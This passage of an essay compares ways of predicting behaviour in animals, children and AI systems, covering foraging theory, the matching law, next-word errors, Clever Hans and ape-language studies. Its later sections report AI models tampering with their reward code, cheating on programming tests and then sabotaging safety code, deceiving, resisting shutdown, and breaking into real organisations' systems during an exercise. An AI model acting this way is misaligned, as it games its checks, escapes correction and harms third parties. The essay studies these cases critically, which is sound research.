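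The response also disputes what the imitation experiment shows. Small networks missed the lowest point because they couldn't find it, so their high bias wasn't evidence of a different goal. This objection is correct, and it also applies to the multiple-choice questions. A model that always gives the same wrong date for a battle probably has a false belief rather than a goal of misleading people.

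In the discussion below the response, one of the paper's researchers agreed that "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been a more precise name for what they measured. The researcher also agreed that they had not studied other kinds of coherence, such as whether a model's errors within a single attempt fit together, and that some of the writing had overstated what the results meant for alignment. Hägele and colleagues now use the term "error incoherence" in their summary and describe its relationship with intelligence as inconsistent.

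They also argue that optimisers are extremely rare among all possible systems, so nobody should expect a language model to become one without considerable effort. The critic replied, using an argument borrowed from a Claude model, that systems that produce grammatical English are just as rare. Developers don't pick systems at random, and they put considerable effort into making models complete long tasks.

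The measurements are still some evidence about goals. A capable system with a stable wrong goal should usually fail in the same direction, as the CoinRun agent did when it ran past the coin. If a model's failures on a task vary without a pattern, no single wrong goal will predict them well, which is a reason not to infer one from them. Such a result is only weak evidence about tasks that draw a model towards something in particular, and Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that bias could dominate where developers have rewarded the wrong thing.

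### Consistency without an objective, and an objective without consistency

An agent can pass every consistency test without pursuing the objective that its choices fit. A shopper who always spends half her money on apples and half on muffins will never violate GARP, because her purchases are exactly those that maximise the number of apples multiplied by the number of muffins. She may have no such aim and only be following a rule that saves her from thinking. As long as only prices and income change, the rule and the objective predict the same purchases. Telling them apart would take something like an outcome devaluation test, such as checking whether she still buys apples after becoming allergic to them.

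An agent can also fail a consistency test because it is good at pursuing its objective. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock will lose to anyone who notices, and the safest strategy is to choose at random, with an equal chance of each move. A player who does this makes individual moves that are as inconsistent as they could be. An observer who knows that she wants to win and that she expects a clever opponent can predict that she will use all three moves about equally over a long match, but not which one she will choose next.

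When several actions are equally good, an agent can also vary its actions and still meet its objective. Someone who wants to get to work on time may take a different street each morning if the streets are equally quick. A language model that repairs the same program thirty times may write thirty different repairs that all pass the tests. The model would look erratic if we compared the text of its repairs, but Hägele and colleagues recorded which tests the program passed, and by that measure it makes no errors. To find evidence of an objective, an observer should therefore look for outcomes that stay the same while the actions vary. A commuter who arrives at nine by five different streets gives better evidence of wanting to be on time than one who does so by the same street every day.

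## Predictions from what selection, learning or training rewards

A consistency test requires a record of an agent's past choices. Without one, an observer can sometimes predict what the agent will do from the process that shaped it. Natural selection favours animals that feed efficiently, so we can try to predict how a bird will feed by working out the most efficient way for it to feed. Training rewards a language model for some answers and not others, so we can try to predict its answers, including its mistakes, from what the training rewarded.

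### When to move to the next bush

Many animals feed in patches, such as berry bushes, that yield less the longer the animal stays. In 1976, the ecologist Eric Charnov worked out when an animal should leave a patch to get the most food per minute. According to his marginal value theorem, it should leave when its rate of finding food in the patch falls to the average rate for the whole habitat, counting travel time.

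Suppose someone picking blackberries gets 120 × t/(t + 2) berries from a bush in t minutes. That is 40 in the first minute, 20 in the second and 12 in the third. If the walk to each new bush takes T minutes, the picker's average number of berries per minute is

120 × t / ((t + 2) × (t + T))

After t minutes, the picker is finding 240/(t + 2)² berries a minute. Setting this equal to the average rate gives t² = 2T, so the best stay is the square root of twice the travel time. With a 2-minute walk, the picker should stay 2 minutes and will collect 60 berries every 4 minutes, or 15 a minute. With an 8-minute walk, the picker should stay 4 minutes and will collect 80 berries every 12 minutes, or just under 7 a minute.

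People do stay longer in a patch when the next one is further away, and Wolfe's *The marginal value theorem (usually) tells you when it is time* reports that the theorem describes their behaviour well in simple laboratory tasks. Other animals also tend to behave in the direction the theorem predicts, for example by preferring richer patches. The theorem is less accurate about exact times. Nonacs (2001), in *State dependent behavior and the Marginal Value Theorem*, reviewed 26 studies that had tested its quantitative predictions, and 23 of them found a discrepancy. In 19 of those, the animals mostly stayed longer than predicted. Bluegill sunfish, for instance, stayed between 4 and 157 per cent longer.

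Imprecision alone can produce more errors in one direction if errors in the other lose more food, so Nonacs was not quite right to argue that it would have produced errors in both directions. With a 2-minute walk, a picker who leaves a minute early gets 11 per cent fewer berries per minute, while one who leaves a minute late gets only 4 per cent fewer. An animal that makes mistakes more often when they lose less food, as the Boltzmann rule assumes, would therefore tend to stay too long. But a picker who overstayed by 157 per cent would get about a fifth fewer berries, which is a large loss to attribute to imprecision.

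The theorem also covers only food. In Nonacs's simulations, a predator might be hiding in a patch. The longer an animal had fed there without being attacked, the safer the patch probably was, so moving to a new one meant running the risk again. The simulated animals that survived best took account of this danger and of their own energy reserves, and tended to stay longer than the theorem predicts. Animals that followed the theorem did only 21 per cent as well under his standard conditions, but 98 per cent as well when he changed the conditions to match the theorem's assumptions.

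Nonacs built this model knowing that animals stay too long, so its prediction of long stays is weak evidence for it. The model makes other predictions that could fail. The theorem implies that a forager should leave every patch it uses equally depleted, but in the simulations the level of depletion often differed between patches and depended on how well fed the animal was. Researchers can also measure danger separately from how long animals stay. But danger doesn't explain why starlings and pigeons in the review stayed longer after a long trip than after a short one, even when the average trip was the same length. That behaviour looks more like a rule based on recent experience.

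Some biologists thought that the habit of repairing models had made the approach worthless. Pierce and Ollason (1987), in *Eight reasons why optimal foraging theory is a complete waste of time*, argued that nobody can test whether animals are optimal. Nonacs and Dill, answering a later critic, replied that the approach generates several competing, testable hypotheses. They thought the charge of untestability applied better to the critic's alternative, that animals settle for whatever is good enough. Pierce and Ollason have a point about the general claim that animals are optimal, since a biologist can always add another cost, but not about a particular model whose assumptions are specified. A prediction such as "stay for 2 minutes" is easy to refute, and many of the studies in Nonacs's review refuted predictions like it.

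### Which prey to eat

Diet theory applies the same reasoning to a predator that meets several kinds of prey. Suppose a large mussel gives a crab 10 units of energy and takes 5 minutes to open, while a small one gives 3 units and takes 3 minutes. If the crab finds a large mussel after every 3 minutes of searching, eating only large mussels gives it 10 units every 8 minutes, or 1.25 a minute. Eating a small mussel yields only 1 unit a minute, so the crab should ignore small ones. If large mussels take 15 minutes to find, eating only those yields 0.5 units a minute, so the crab should also eat every small mussel it meets.

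Two of the theory's predictions are surprising. Whether the crab ignores small mussels shouldn't depend on how common they are, and the crab should switch abruptly from eating all of them to eating none.

In *The Effects of a Competitor on the Foraging Behaviour*, shore crabs with plenty of mussels chose sizes close to those predicted, and took less valuable sizes as the best ones ran out. The prediction that foragers abruptly drop the less profitable prey once the better kind is common enough has done less well. In *Are great tits (Parus major) really optimal foragers?*, the birds ate the more profitable prey 95 per cent of the time they met it, but they never entirely stopped eating the other kind, however common the better prey became.

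In 2001, the ecologists Andrew Sih and Bent Christensen reviewed tests of diet theory and found that it worked well for prey that stay still, such as mussels and seeds, and poorly for prey that move. *Increasing availability of palatable prey induces predator-dependence* describes their two explanations. The first is that researchers often timed only how long a predator took to eat its prey after catching it, and left out the chase. The second is that what a predator eats may depend more on what it manages to catch than on what it prefers, so a fox that has eaten only slow, skinny rabbits may have chased every fat one it saw and failed to catch them.

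If these explanations are right, the theory should also work for prey that can move but seldom escape. Cicadas seldom escape the wasps that hunt them, because they rely on camouflage and fly much less well than the wasps. *Near-Optimal Foraging in the Pacific Cicada Killer Sphecius convallis Patton* reports growing evidence that these wasps choose cicadas by size. In a related species, large wasps took large cicadas more often than expected by chance.

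### Pigeons that match

The marginal value theorem requires a forager to respond to how much food it will get in the next minute, which may be less than its average per minute over the last few minutes. Pigeons seem to be bad at making a similar distinction.

Baum (2020) traces the research on this to an observation that Richard Herrnstein published in 1961. When pigeons could peck two keys for food, they divided their pecks in roughly the proportions in which the keys had paid. This became known as the matching law:

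B₁ / (B₁ + B₂) = R₁ / (R₁ + R₂)

Here B₁ and B₂ are the numbers of pecks on the two keys, and R₁ and R₂ are the numbers of rewards the bird got from each key.

Matching is often a good way to get food. On an interval schedule, a reward becomes available after a certain time and stays available until the bird pecks. Even a poor key is worth checking occasionally, since a reward has probably become available there since the last visit. *Matching Behavior as a Tradeoff* notes that matching is optimal or nearly so when both keys work this way. On a ratio schedule, a reward arrives after a certain number of pecks, and pecking elsewhere brings it no closer. With two ratio keys, the best policy is to use only the one that needs fewer pecks. Herrnstein and Loveland (1975), in *Maximizing and matching on concurrent ratio schedules*, found that pigeons usually do this. This behaviour also satisfies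 the matching law, because one key then gets all the pecks and provides all the rewards.

Experimenters can separate matching from maximising by putting a ratio schedule on one key and an interval schedule on the other. Suppose a pigeon pecks once a second. The ratio key rewards one peck in 16 on average. On the interval key, a new reward becomes available about 30 seconds after the bird collects the last one.

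| Share of pecks on the ratio key | Rewards a minute from the ratio key | Rewards a minute from the interval key | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.88 | 1.88 | 3.75 |
| 90% | 3.38 | 1.50 | 4.88 |

A bird that divides its pecks equally between the keys is matching, because it also gets half its rewards from each. It would get 30 per cent more food by pecking mostly at the ratio key and checking the interval key about every ten seconds. But each key currently yields one reward for every 16 pecks, so neither seems better. To do better, the bird would have to notice that an extra peck adds 1/16 of a reward on the ratio key but only about 1/256 on the interval key, because it already collects nearly all the rewards there soon after they become available.

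Herrnstein and Heyman (1979), in *Is matching compatible with reinforcement maximization on concurrent variable interval variable ratio?*, gave four pigeons a choice between a variable-interval key and a variable-ratio key. The birds roughly matched their choices to the share of food they got from each key. They somewhat favoured the ratio key in pecks and the interval key in time, whereas maximising food would have required a strong preference for the ratio key. Prelec (1982) argued that animals' failure to respond to the value of the next peck counts against the idea that they maximise anything, not just food.

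One reply is that the birds valued rest as well as food. A pigeon loses little by pausing at an interval key, since time brings the next reward closer whether or not it pecks. This reply led to a new test. *Matching and Maximizing with Concurrent Ratio-Interval Schedules* (1983) describes an arrangement that removed most of the advantage of resting. Pecking one key advanced only its own ratio schedule, while pecking the other advanced the schedules for both. The pigeons favoured the key that advanced both, as maximising predicts.

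Sakai and Fukai (2008), in *When Does Reward Maximization Lead to Matching Law?*, offered another way to reconcile the two accounts. They proved that a learner trying to maximise its average reward will end up matching if it ignores how its past choices affect each option's current chance of reward. In the example above, such a pigeon would treat "one reward in 16 pecks" as a fixed property of the interval key, although the rate is that low because the bird keeps pecking it. On this explanation, the bird is still trying to maximise reward but has a false belief about how rewards arise. The explanation also predicts that the bird will do badly whenever its own choices change the odds, but an observer needs only the matching law to predict the pecks.

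*Is There a Decisive Test Between Matching and Maximizing?* (1988) concludes that the two are compatible, with maximizing describing what choice achieves and matching describing its structure. They may be compatible as descriptions, but matching is the better predictor of further pecks in Herrnstein and Heyman's experiment.

### Children who keep looking

Young children often pass up rewards they could easily get. In 2021, Nathaniel Blanco and Vladimir Sloutsky had adults and children aged about four choose repeatedly among four cartoon creatures, one of which gave far more sweets than the others. The adults soon settled on that one. The children kept going back to the others, often in a regular order. In 2019, Eric Schulz and his colleagues had 110 children aged 7 to 11 and 50 adults search a grid of tiles for points, where neighbouring tiles gave similar numbers of points. The children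 explored more than the adults and scored fewer points.

Researchers often account for this by adding a bonus for information:

score = expected reward + β × uncertainty

Suppose a familiar box always contains 10 sweets, and a child expects a new box to contain about 7, give or take 4. If β is 0, the child should take the familiar box. If β is 1, the new box scores 7 + 4 = 11, so the child should open it. Once the child has looked inside, the uncertainty bonus disappears.

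Which options children explore is a better test of the bonus than how much they explore, because a large enough β can fit almost any amount of exploring. A child seeking information should prefer the options it knows least about, while a careless one should pick at random. Schulz and his colleagues fitted their model to some rounds of the game and used it to predict choices in the rest. Children had a larger bonus than adults but were not reliably more random. They were also slower to generalise from one tile to its neighbours, so they had more to find out. Part of their exploring therefore came from their beliefs about the grid and can be explained without a special objective.

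The regular order in Blanco and Sloutsky's experiment is less clear evidence. A child would return to the creature they had neglected longest whether they wanted to reduce uncertainty or just thought every creature should have a turn.

It also matters whether children want information for its own sake or to get more sweets. If they want it to get more sweets, they should stop exploring on the last turn, when they can no longer use what they learn. In 2017, Leah Somerville and her colleagues tested people aged 12 to 28 on games in which they had either one choice left or several. The older participants explored more when they had several choices left than when they had one. This difference was much smaller among the youngest, which suggests that they were not exploring to earn more later in the game.

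Emily Liquin and Alison Gopnik reported a similar result in 2022 with children from preschool age upwards. In their game, players decided whether to try objects that might win or lose them stars. Adults tended to avoid a whole group of objects after a few losses, so they never discovered that some of them were good. Children kept trying them and learned the true pattern better, even though they, like the adults, expected exploring to lose them stars. Curiosity predicts the children's behaviour better than a plan to collect stars does. Adding information to the objective can therefore help predict behaviour rather than just fit it afterwards, provided that we treat information as something children want in itself and fix the size of the bonus before looking at the behaviour.

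### What selection favours and what an animal wants

Natural selection may well have favoured curious children because what they learn is useful for decades. Even so, a child opening a box may just want to know what is inside, without thinking about adulthood.

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) gives an example where the difference matters. People evolved a strong liking for fatty foods when such foods were scarce and their calories were valuable. While those foods stayed scarce, assuming that people eat what keeps them alive predicted much the same meals as assuming that they eat fat because they like it. Now that doughnuts and ice cream are easy to get, the second assumption predicts what people order far better, although selection still explains where the taste came from.

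An observer can still use selection to predict an animal's abilities without deciding what the animal wants. Another of McCoy and colleagues' examples is Clark's nutcracker, a bird that stores thousands of seeds each year and finds them months later. Selection should have made such a bird good at remembering places, and in tests it does better than the scrub jay, which depends much less on stored seeds. The prediction is correct whether or not the nutcracker remembers places in order to eat.

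The philosopher Patrick Butlin draws a related distinction between having a function and having a goal. A heart has the function of pumping blood because selection favoured hearts for pumping blood, but a heart doesn't pursue anything. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) argues that a network trained to label photographs likewise has a function but no goals. Training corrects each answer separately, and no answer affects which photograph comes next. A program that learns to play video games is different, because its moves change what it sees next, and training passes credit for a high score back to the earlier moves that made it possible. The program can therefore learn to make a move that scores nothing itself but leads to points later. Butlin thinks that this kind of learning gives a system goals.

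By this standard, pretraining alone wouldn't give a language model goals, because the model's guess at the next word doesn't change the text it learns from. Reinforcement learning on long tasks might, because the model's early steps affect what it faces later. But a system's goal may differ from the one its training rewarded, as the agent that ran past the coin showed. Butlin's argument is about which histories produce goals, so an observer still has to find out what those goals are.

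### Errors predicted from next-word training

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy and colleagues proposed predicting a language model's mistakes from its training in next-word prediction, also called autoregression. If a model has learned to produce probable text, it should do better when the right answer is probable text, even on a task where probability is irrelevant.

Counting letters is such a task. Suppose a list contains 29 letters, and the model's processing of it supports 29 over 30 by two to one, but 30 appears five times as often as 29 in the text the model learned from. By Bayes' rule, the odds are then 5 to 2 in favour of 30, the wrong answer. Leaning towards the more common number when the evidence is unclear is sensible for a system that has to guess the next word of a web page, but it is a fault when someone wants an exact count. The fault should shrink as the model gets better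 at counting, because if its processing supported 29 by a thousand to one, the greater frequency of 30 would hardly matter.

GPT-4, the best model tested, made errors of this kind. It correctly counted a list of 30 letters but also answered 30 for a list of 29. It reversed a list of words correctly 97 per cent of the time when the answer was a probable sentence and 53 per cent of the time when it was not. In a shift cipher, each letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of messages when the hidden text was a probable sentence and 13 per cent when it was improbable.

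How common the task was also affected performance. Shifting letters by 13 places is over a hundred times more common on the internet than shifting them by 12, though it is no easier. GPT-4 perfectly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" with a shift of 13, but for the same sentence with a shift of 12, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

An observer who knew only the assigned task would not have expected that, because a system that understands the cipher and is trying to decode it should manage a shift of 12 places as well as one of 13. The training objective was a better basis for prediction, and using it did not require assuming that GPT-4 wanted to write probable sentences. People make similar mistakes when they read bad handwriting, since they too combine unclear evidence with what they expect to see. The experiments therefore support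 a claim about where the model's expectations came from, but do not establish what, if anything, it was trying to do.

McCoy and colleagues also had to assume that the model was a statistical system with limited ability, because the training objective alone would not have predicted its errors. A perfect predictor of text would decode the cipher perfectly, since the instructions leave only one correct continuation. Similarly, someone predicting when the ants on stilts would stop had to know how ants measure distance.

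### Reasoning models and what remains of the effect

In 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to write out its reasoning before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, tested whether o1 had the same weakness. It did much better than earlier models on most of the tasks, but its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable sentences to 92 per cent for the most probable.

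The difference between common and rare tasks had nearly disappeared, though partly because both were easy for o1. When the researchers made the tasks harder, for example by using words that all began with the same letter in the sorting task, o1 again did better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. It formed acronyms from the second letters of words almost as accurately as from the first letters (99.9 per cent against 100), but generated far more text to do so. McCoy and colleagues concluded that an observer has to consider every kind of training a system has received. An observer could predict o1's improvement from its training in reasoning, but would also need to know about its next-word training to predict the pattern in its remaining errors.

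Current models no longer make many of these errors. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) tested six models on letter counting and found that their overall accuracy was 80.3 per cent without reasoning and 99.3 per cent with a high level of reasoning. Two Claude models were right every time in both conditions. *Counting on Thinking* (2026) found that seven models did poorly at judging which of two letters appeared more often when they had to answer immediately, largely because they gave too much weight to the last few letters. Reasoning made them weigh the whole sequence almost evenly.

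Even the best models can lose count of a long list of identical items. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) tested 205 models on strings of identical items. Every model with a measurable limit eventually lost count, at a median of 50 items. Claude Fable 5 kept count up to 317 items, and the best model up to 627. Turning on reasoning did not change the median.

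Many wrong answers were round numbers regardless of the true count, as we would expect from a system trained to predict the next word that has to guess. Others were wrong by exactly a hundred. One model apparently lost the hundred before it began to write the answer, rather than favouring a familiar number, because it kept making the same error when it had to write the answer in words or as separate digits, and its last digit was still right. Knowing that a model was trained on next-word prediction therefore helps us predict what it will say after losing count, but not when that will happen. Dai and Fan studied how models keep track of long sequences to find out why they lose count.

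Models trained on similar text can still have different expectations. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, gave small models strings of random letters and asked which alphabet shift had produced them. The strings contained no evidence for any of the 26 possible shifts, yet each model favoured some of them, and the favourites differed between models. An observer could have predicted that each model would have favourites, but would have had to test it to find out which ones.

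Researchers disagree about how far this applies to the strongest reasoning models. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati suggests that they mostly retrieve and combine patterns from training and seldom learn a general procedure. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI replies that the best-known failures came from a quirk of now-obsolete models. In May 2026, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics, so the prediction that such a model can do only what is common on the internet is plainly a bad one. The 51 and 13 per cent figures are now of historical interest, but the narrower prediction that a model's remaining errors will lean towards familiar answers has held up better.

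### Whether a trained system pursues its reward

In the 2022 essay "Reward is not the optimization target", the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that it is usually a mistake to conclude that a model trained by reinforcement learning has reward as its goal.

Turner argues that when an action earns a reward in training, the algorithm strengthens whatever computation in the network led to that action. The network needn't represent the reward at all. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot is processing information about rubbish and bins as it works, so the button press strengthens that processing. Later the robot learns that the button exists and that it could press the button itself. Turner asks why it would, since training has made it good at getting rubbish into bins and has never rewarded it for a plan about buttons. Similarly, many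 people know that heroin would be intensely rewarding and avoid it for that reason.

The opposing view is that a capable enough system will work out what its rewards depend on. The computer scientists Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne defended a version of it in 2022. They imagined a box that displays a number showing how well the world is going, and a camera that reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent's experience fits both the hypothesis that reward depends on the number on the box and the hypothesis that it depends on the number the camera sees. An agent that plans to get reward has a reason to find out which is true, and can do so by holding a piece of paper with a high number on it in front of the camera. If the reward goes up, the agent learns that reward depends on what the camera sees, so it no longer needs the number on the box to be high.

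Each of these arguments is reasonable given its assumptions, but the assumptions differ. Cohen and his colleagues assume an agent that already plans to get reward and is unsure what produces it. Turner questions whether training would produce such an agent. His argument is weaker for a system built to search for the plan it predicts will get the most reward, and for one whose training repeatedly rewards plans about the scoring itself. For example, if a model does well on programming tasks by thinking about how the tests work, training strengthens that kind of thinking.

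Anthropic researchers tested something close to this in 2024. They trained a model on a series of tasks that let it cheat in increasingly serious ways, then gave it access to the code that calculated its reward. It changed the code in its own favour in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 700. A comparison model without that training never did so in 100,000 trials. Cheating had therefore spread to a new situation. An observer who assumed the model was only trying to complete its tasks would not have predicted this. But a model that simply pursued reward should have changed the code nearly every time it saw the chance.

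### The same cheating with and without permission

A later Anthropic study, published in November 2025, varied the meaning of a rewarded action while keeping the action and the reward the same. The researchers first trained a model on documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, such as making a program stop early with a signal that the testing software treats as success. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on real programming tasks that they knew were open to such tricks, and it learned to use them.

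As the model learned to cheat, it began to misbehave in ways that training had not rewarded. It cooperated with people who had harmful aims and reasoned about hiding its goals. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, including code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of trials.

In another version, they added a line to the training instructions telling the model that cheating was acceptable here. The model cheated just as readily, in more than 99 per cent of cases by the end, and earned the same reward for it. But the other misbehaviour was 75 to 90 per cent less common.

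If the model had only learned to pursue reward, the extra line should have made little difference, because the same tricks earned the same reward with or without it. The researchers suggest that the model learned something closer to a role. In pretraining text, people who cheat when it is forbidden often do other bad things too. Rewarding a model for forbidden cheating may therefore strengthen an untrustworthy persona, while rewarding it for permitted cheating may strengthen an obedient one.

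This fits Turner's view that reward strengthens whatever produced the action, but that view predicts little by itself. To predict this result, someone would have had to know in advance that permission would change what produced the cheating. Another possible, more mundane explanation is that the model with permission learned to misbehave only when told it was allowed to, and so behaved better when nobody had told it that. The researchers had also taught the model the tricks beforehand, so the study shows what can follow from cheating but not how often ordinary training leads to it.

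The rewards are not enough to infer either explanation. An observer with a record of every action and reward, without the instructions, could have predicted that both models would go on cheating at programming tests, but would have had no reason to trust one more than the other with the safety code.

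## Case reports: apes, a horse and AI systems in use

Many beliefs about what animals and machines want rest on a few striking cases. A single case can prove that something is possible, but not how often it happens, and it rarely shows why. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tennis player who calls an opponent's serve out when it was in. The player may be cheating or may have misjudged the ball, and we would have to check many calls to find out which.

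Even to show that something is possible, a case report must describe the case cautiously. When the chimpanzee Washoe first saw a swan, she made the signs for "water" and "bird". This shows that a chimpanzee can make those two signs in a row, but not that Washoe was inventing a name for swans.

### Clever Hans

In the early 1900s, a retired Berlin schoolteacher called Wilhelm von Osten showed crowds a horse, Hans, that answered sums by tapping a hoof. In 1904, a commission that included a psychologist and a circus manager found no sign of a trick. Hans could also answer strangers when von Osten was away, so a secret signal from his owner seemed unlikely.

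The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied what the questioner knew. Hans was nearly always right when the questioner knew the answer and nearly always wrong when nobody present did. He also did badly when blinkers stopped him from seeing the questioner. Pfungst noticed that people leaned forward slightly after asking a question, to watch the hoof, and raised their heads slightly when Hans reached the right number. They did not realise they were doing this. Pfungst could start and stop the tapping by making the same movements on purpose, without asking anything.

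When the questioner knew the answer, the horse would tap the same number whether it was doing arithmetic or responding to cues, so more public shows would not have revealed which it was doing. The commission had considered only arithmetic and deliberate fraud, but the horse was responding to unintentional cues.

People were wrong about what Hans knew, not about what he wanted. He got food for right answers, and "he wants the food" was still a good explanation after Pfungst's tests. If we also assume he believed that he would get food by stopping his taps when the questioner's head moved, we can predict both his errors and his successes.

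### Washoe, Nim and the sixteen signs

In the 1960s, Allen and Beatrix Gardner began raising a chimpanzee, Washoe, much like a human child and teaching her American Sign Language. Within a few years she had learned 132 signs. Francine Patterson later reported that a gorilla, Koko, had learned over a thousand. The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped to confirm such results with another chimpanzee, Nim, and imagined taking him to Africa to interpret for wild chimpanzees.

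Some of Nim's signing looked grammatical at first. For example, he usually put "more" before the thing he wanted. Terrace and his colleagues changed their minds after studying video recordings, and published their analysis in 1979. As children learn, their sentences grow longer and carry more information, but the average length of Nim's stayed below two signs. His longest string, of sixteen signs, began "Give orange me give eat orange me eat orange", and the remaining seven signs added only one new word, "you".

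The recordings also showed how much his teachers were prompting him. Nearly two-fifths of what Nim signed copied all or part of what a teacher had just signed, and only about 12 per cent came without a teacher signing first. Terrace concluded that Nim was mostly imitating his teachers and making signs until he got what he wanted. Nim's longer strings repeated the same few signs, as they would if he was begging, whereas longer sentences should have added information to "give me orange". Terrace thought that Washoe, when asked what she could see, might have signed "water bird" just to name the water and then the bird.

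Those who defended the apes replied that Terrace had studied a badly taught chimpanzee. Nim had about sixty teachers, who drilled him in a small, bare classroom. In 1989, Chris O'Sullivan and Carey Yeager reported that Nim signed more spontaneously in relaxed conversation than in training sessions. So the classroom conditions partly explain Terrace's percentages, although more spontaneous signing is not evidence of grammar.

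The Gardners had also tested vocabulary by having chimpanzees name pictures that the people recording their signs could not see. The chimpanzees did far better than chance, which rules out the kind of cueing that explained Hans's answers. This result shows that they could name things, but not that they could make sentences.

The strongest evidence for language ability in apes came from Kanzi, a bonobo. In 1993, Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and her colleagues reported that he correctly carried out 72 per cent of 660 spoken requests, most of them unfamiliar combinations of words. A two-year-old girl managed 66 per cent. For many of the requests, Kanzi couldn't see the speaker. Unlike "water bird", these were held-out tests, and they are good evidence that he understood simple sentences. Summerfield and colleagues write that the excitement about ape language came to nothing, which is fair about apes'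 ability to make sentences but too harsh about their ability to understand them.

### Four criticisms of research on scheming

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute think research on "scheming" in AI systems is repeating the mistakes of the ape-language projects. Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that people did not intend.

Their first criticism is that much of the evidence is anecdotal. In a famous case, GPT-4 supposedly hired a worker through TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and falsely told the worker it was blind. People who retell this often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and used the website on the model's behalf.

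Summerfield and colleagues also object that many studies lack a hypothesis and a control condition. One study reported that models cheated at chess against a strong program. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position in 74 per cent of games, which Summerfield and colleagues accept as cheating. But the study also counted unexpected moves as cheating because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, although such moves could simply be bad ones.

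Researchers also seldom specify what would count as scheming. Many tests give a model two conflicting goals and treat its choice as sinister. Suppose a model is told to recommend one dessert, then learns that another is better, and wavers between them. Nobody would be alarmed, but Summerfield and colleagues argue that many reported cases of scheming have the same structure.

Finally, Summerfield and colleagues think that researchers exaggerate when they describe their results. De Wynter's count of papers assuming human-like traits also supports this complaint. One team found that models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use, and concluded that models often know when they are being evaluated. Summerfield and colleagues reply that a program can sort indoor from outdoor photographs without knowing whether its own computer is indoors. To support the stronger claim,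 researchers would need to show that a model behaves differently when it is being tested itself.

Researchers have answered some of these criticisms. One team that reported a model deceiving its manager about insider trading called the result an existence proof and declined to estimate how common such deception was, which is a proper use of a single case. In a 2024 study, Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, told models to achieve their goal at all costs, but it also found rare cases of scheming without such strong wording. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research measured how often models secretly withheld or distorted information across a large set of scenarios. The rate for o3 was about 13 per cent, and fell to 0.4 per cent after training against this behaviour. Measuring rates largely addresses the complaint about anecdotes, but it does not show why the models behaved this way.

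Summerfield and colleagues also considered the reply that scheming on instruction is still scheming, and still dangerous. They answered that a model that schemes only when told to is less worrying, because people can tell it to do something else. The difference also matters for prediction, because someone who expects a model to follow instructions will rely on the prompt much more than someone who expects it to pursue a hidden goal. They conceded one weakness in their comparison with apes, since chimpanzees do not become more capable every few months.

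### Models that ignored a shutdown instruction

In 2025, the non-profit Palisade Research reported that some models working on mathematics problems had prevented their own shutdown, sometimes despite an explicit instruction to allow it. Many people took this as a sign of self-preservation.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind re-examined the result later that year and reached a more ordinary explanation. The models had been told both to finish the problems and to accept a shutdown that would prevent them from finishing. When the researchers made clear that the shutdown took priority, the models they tested complied.

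Palisade then ran more tests with clearer instructions. Models resisted less often, but some still did sometimes. Models were also more likely to resist when told they would never run again.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda's explanation fits most of the original cases. A model that wanted to survive should resist shutdown no matter which instruction has priority, while a model confused by conflicting orders should stop resisting once somebody resolves the conflict. The remaining cases show that confusion doesn't explain all the resistance, but they don't establish self-preservation either, because a model that training had made very persistent might also keep putting the task first.

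The effect of "never run again" is harder to explain by persistence at the task alone. It could reflect a wish to continue, or the model could be writing what a character in a story would do after hearing those words. A useful test would be to announce the shutdown after the model has finished its task, when self-preservation would still give it a reason to resist but persistence would not.

### Claude models that took the internet for a simulation

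In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity exercises. Claude was instructed to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional company's machine and told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

Anthropic at first blamed the error, thinking that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the exercise. This seemed reasonable, since Claude had repeatedly written in its reasoning that they were. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, withdrew that explanation, and said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements. It now attributed the behaviour to Claude pursuing the task recklessly and reasoning in a biased way about whether its surroundings were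 real.

The most worrying case involved Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence by itself, and the copies judged that 79 per cent of the evidence probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1 per cent of its actions.

Anthropic also restarted the model from points in the record after changing what it had just seen. When Anthropic added signs of a real internet shortly before the model committed to its most harmful plan, the share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent. Yet it still went ahead about as often, in roughly 45 per cent of replays. It gave up the plan in every replay only when a message stated outright that the target was real, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

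The original attribution, that Claude wanted to complete the exercise without harming anyone and mistakenly thought it was harmless, does not predict this behaviour, because such an agent should become more cautious as its doubts grow. An agent that cared only about the task does not fit either, because it should have carried on even after the unambiguous message. A hidden hostile goal fits worse still, because Anthropic found no attempt to conceal anything and no aim beyond the assigned task.

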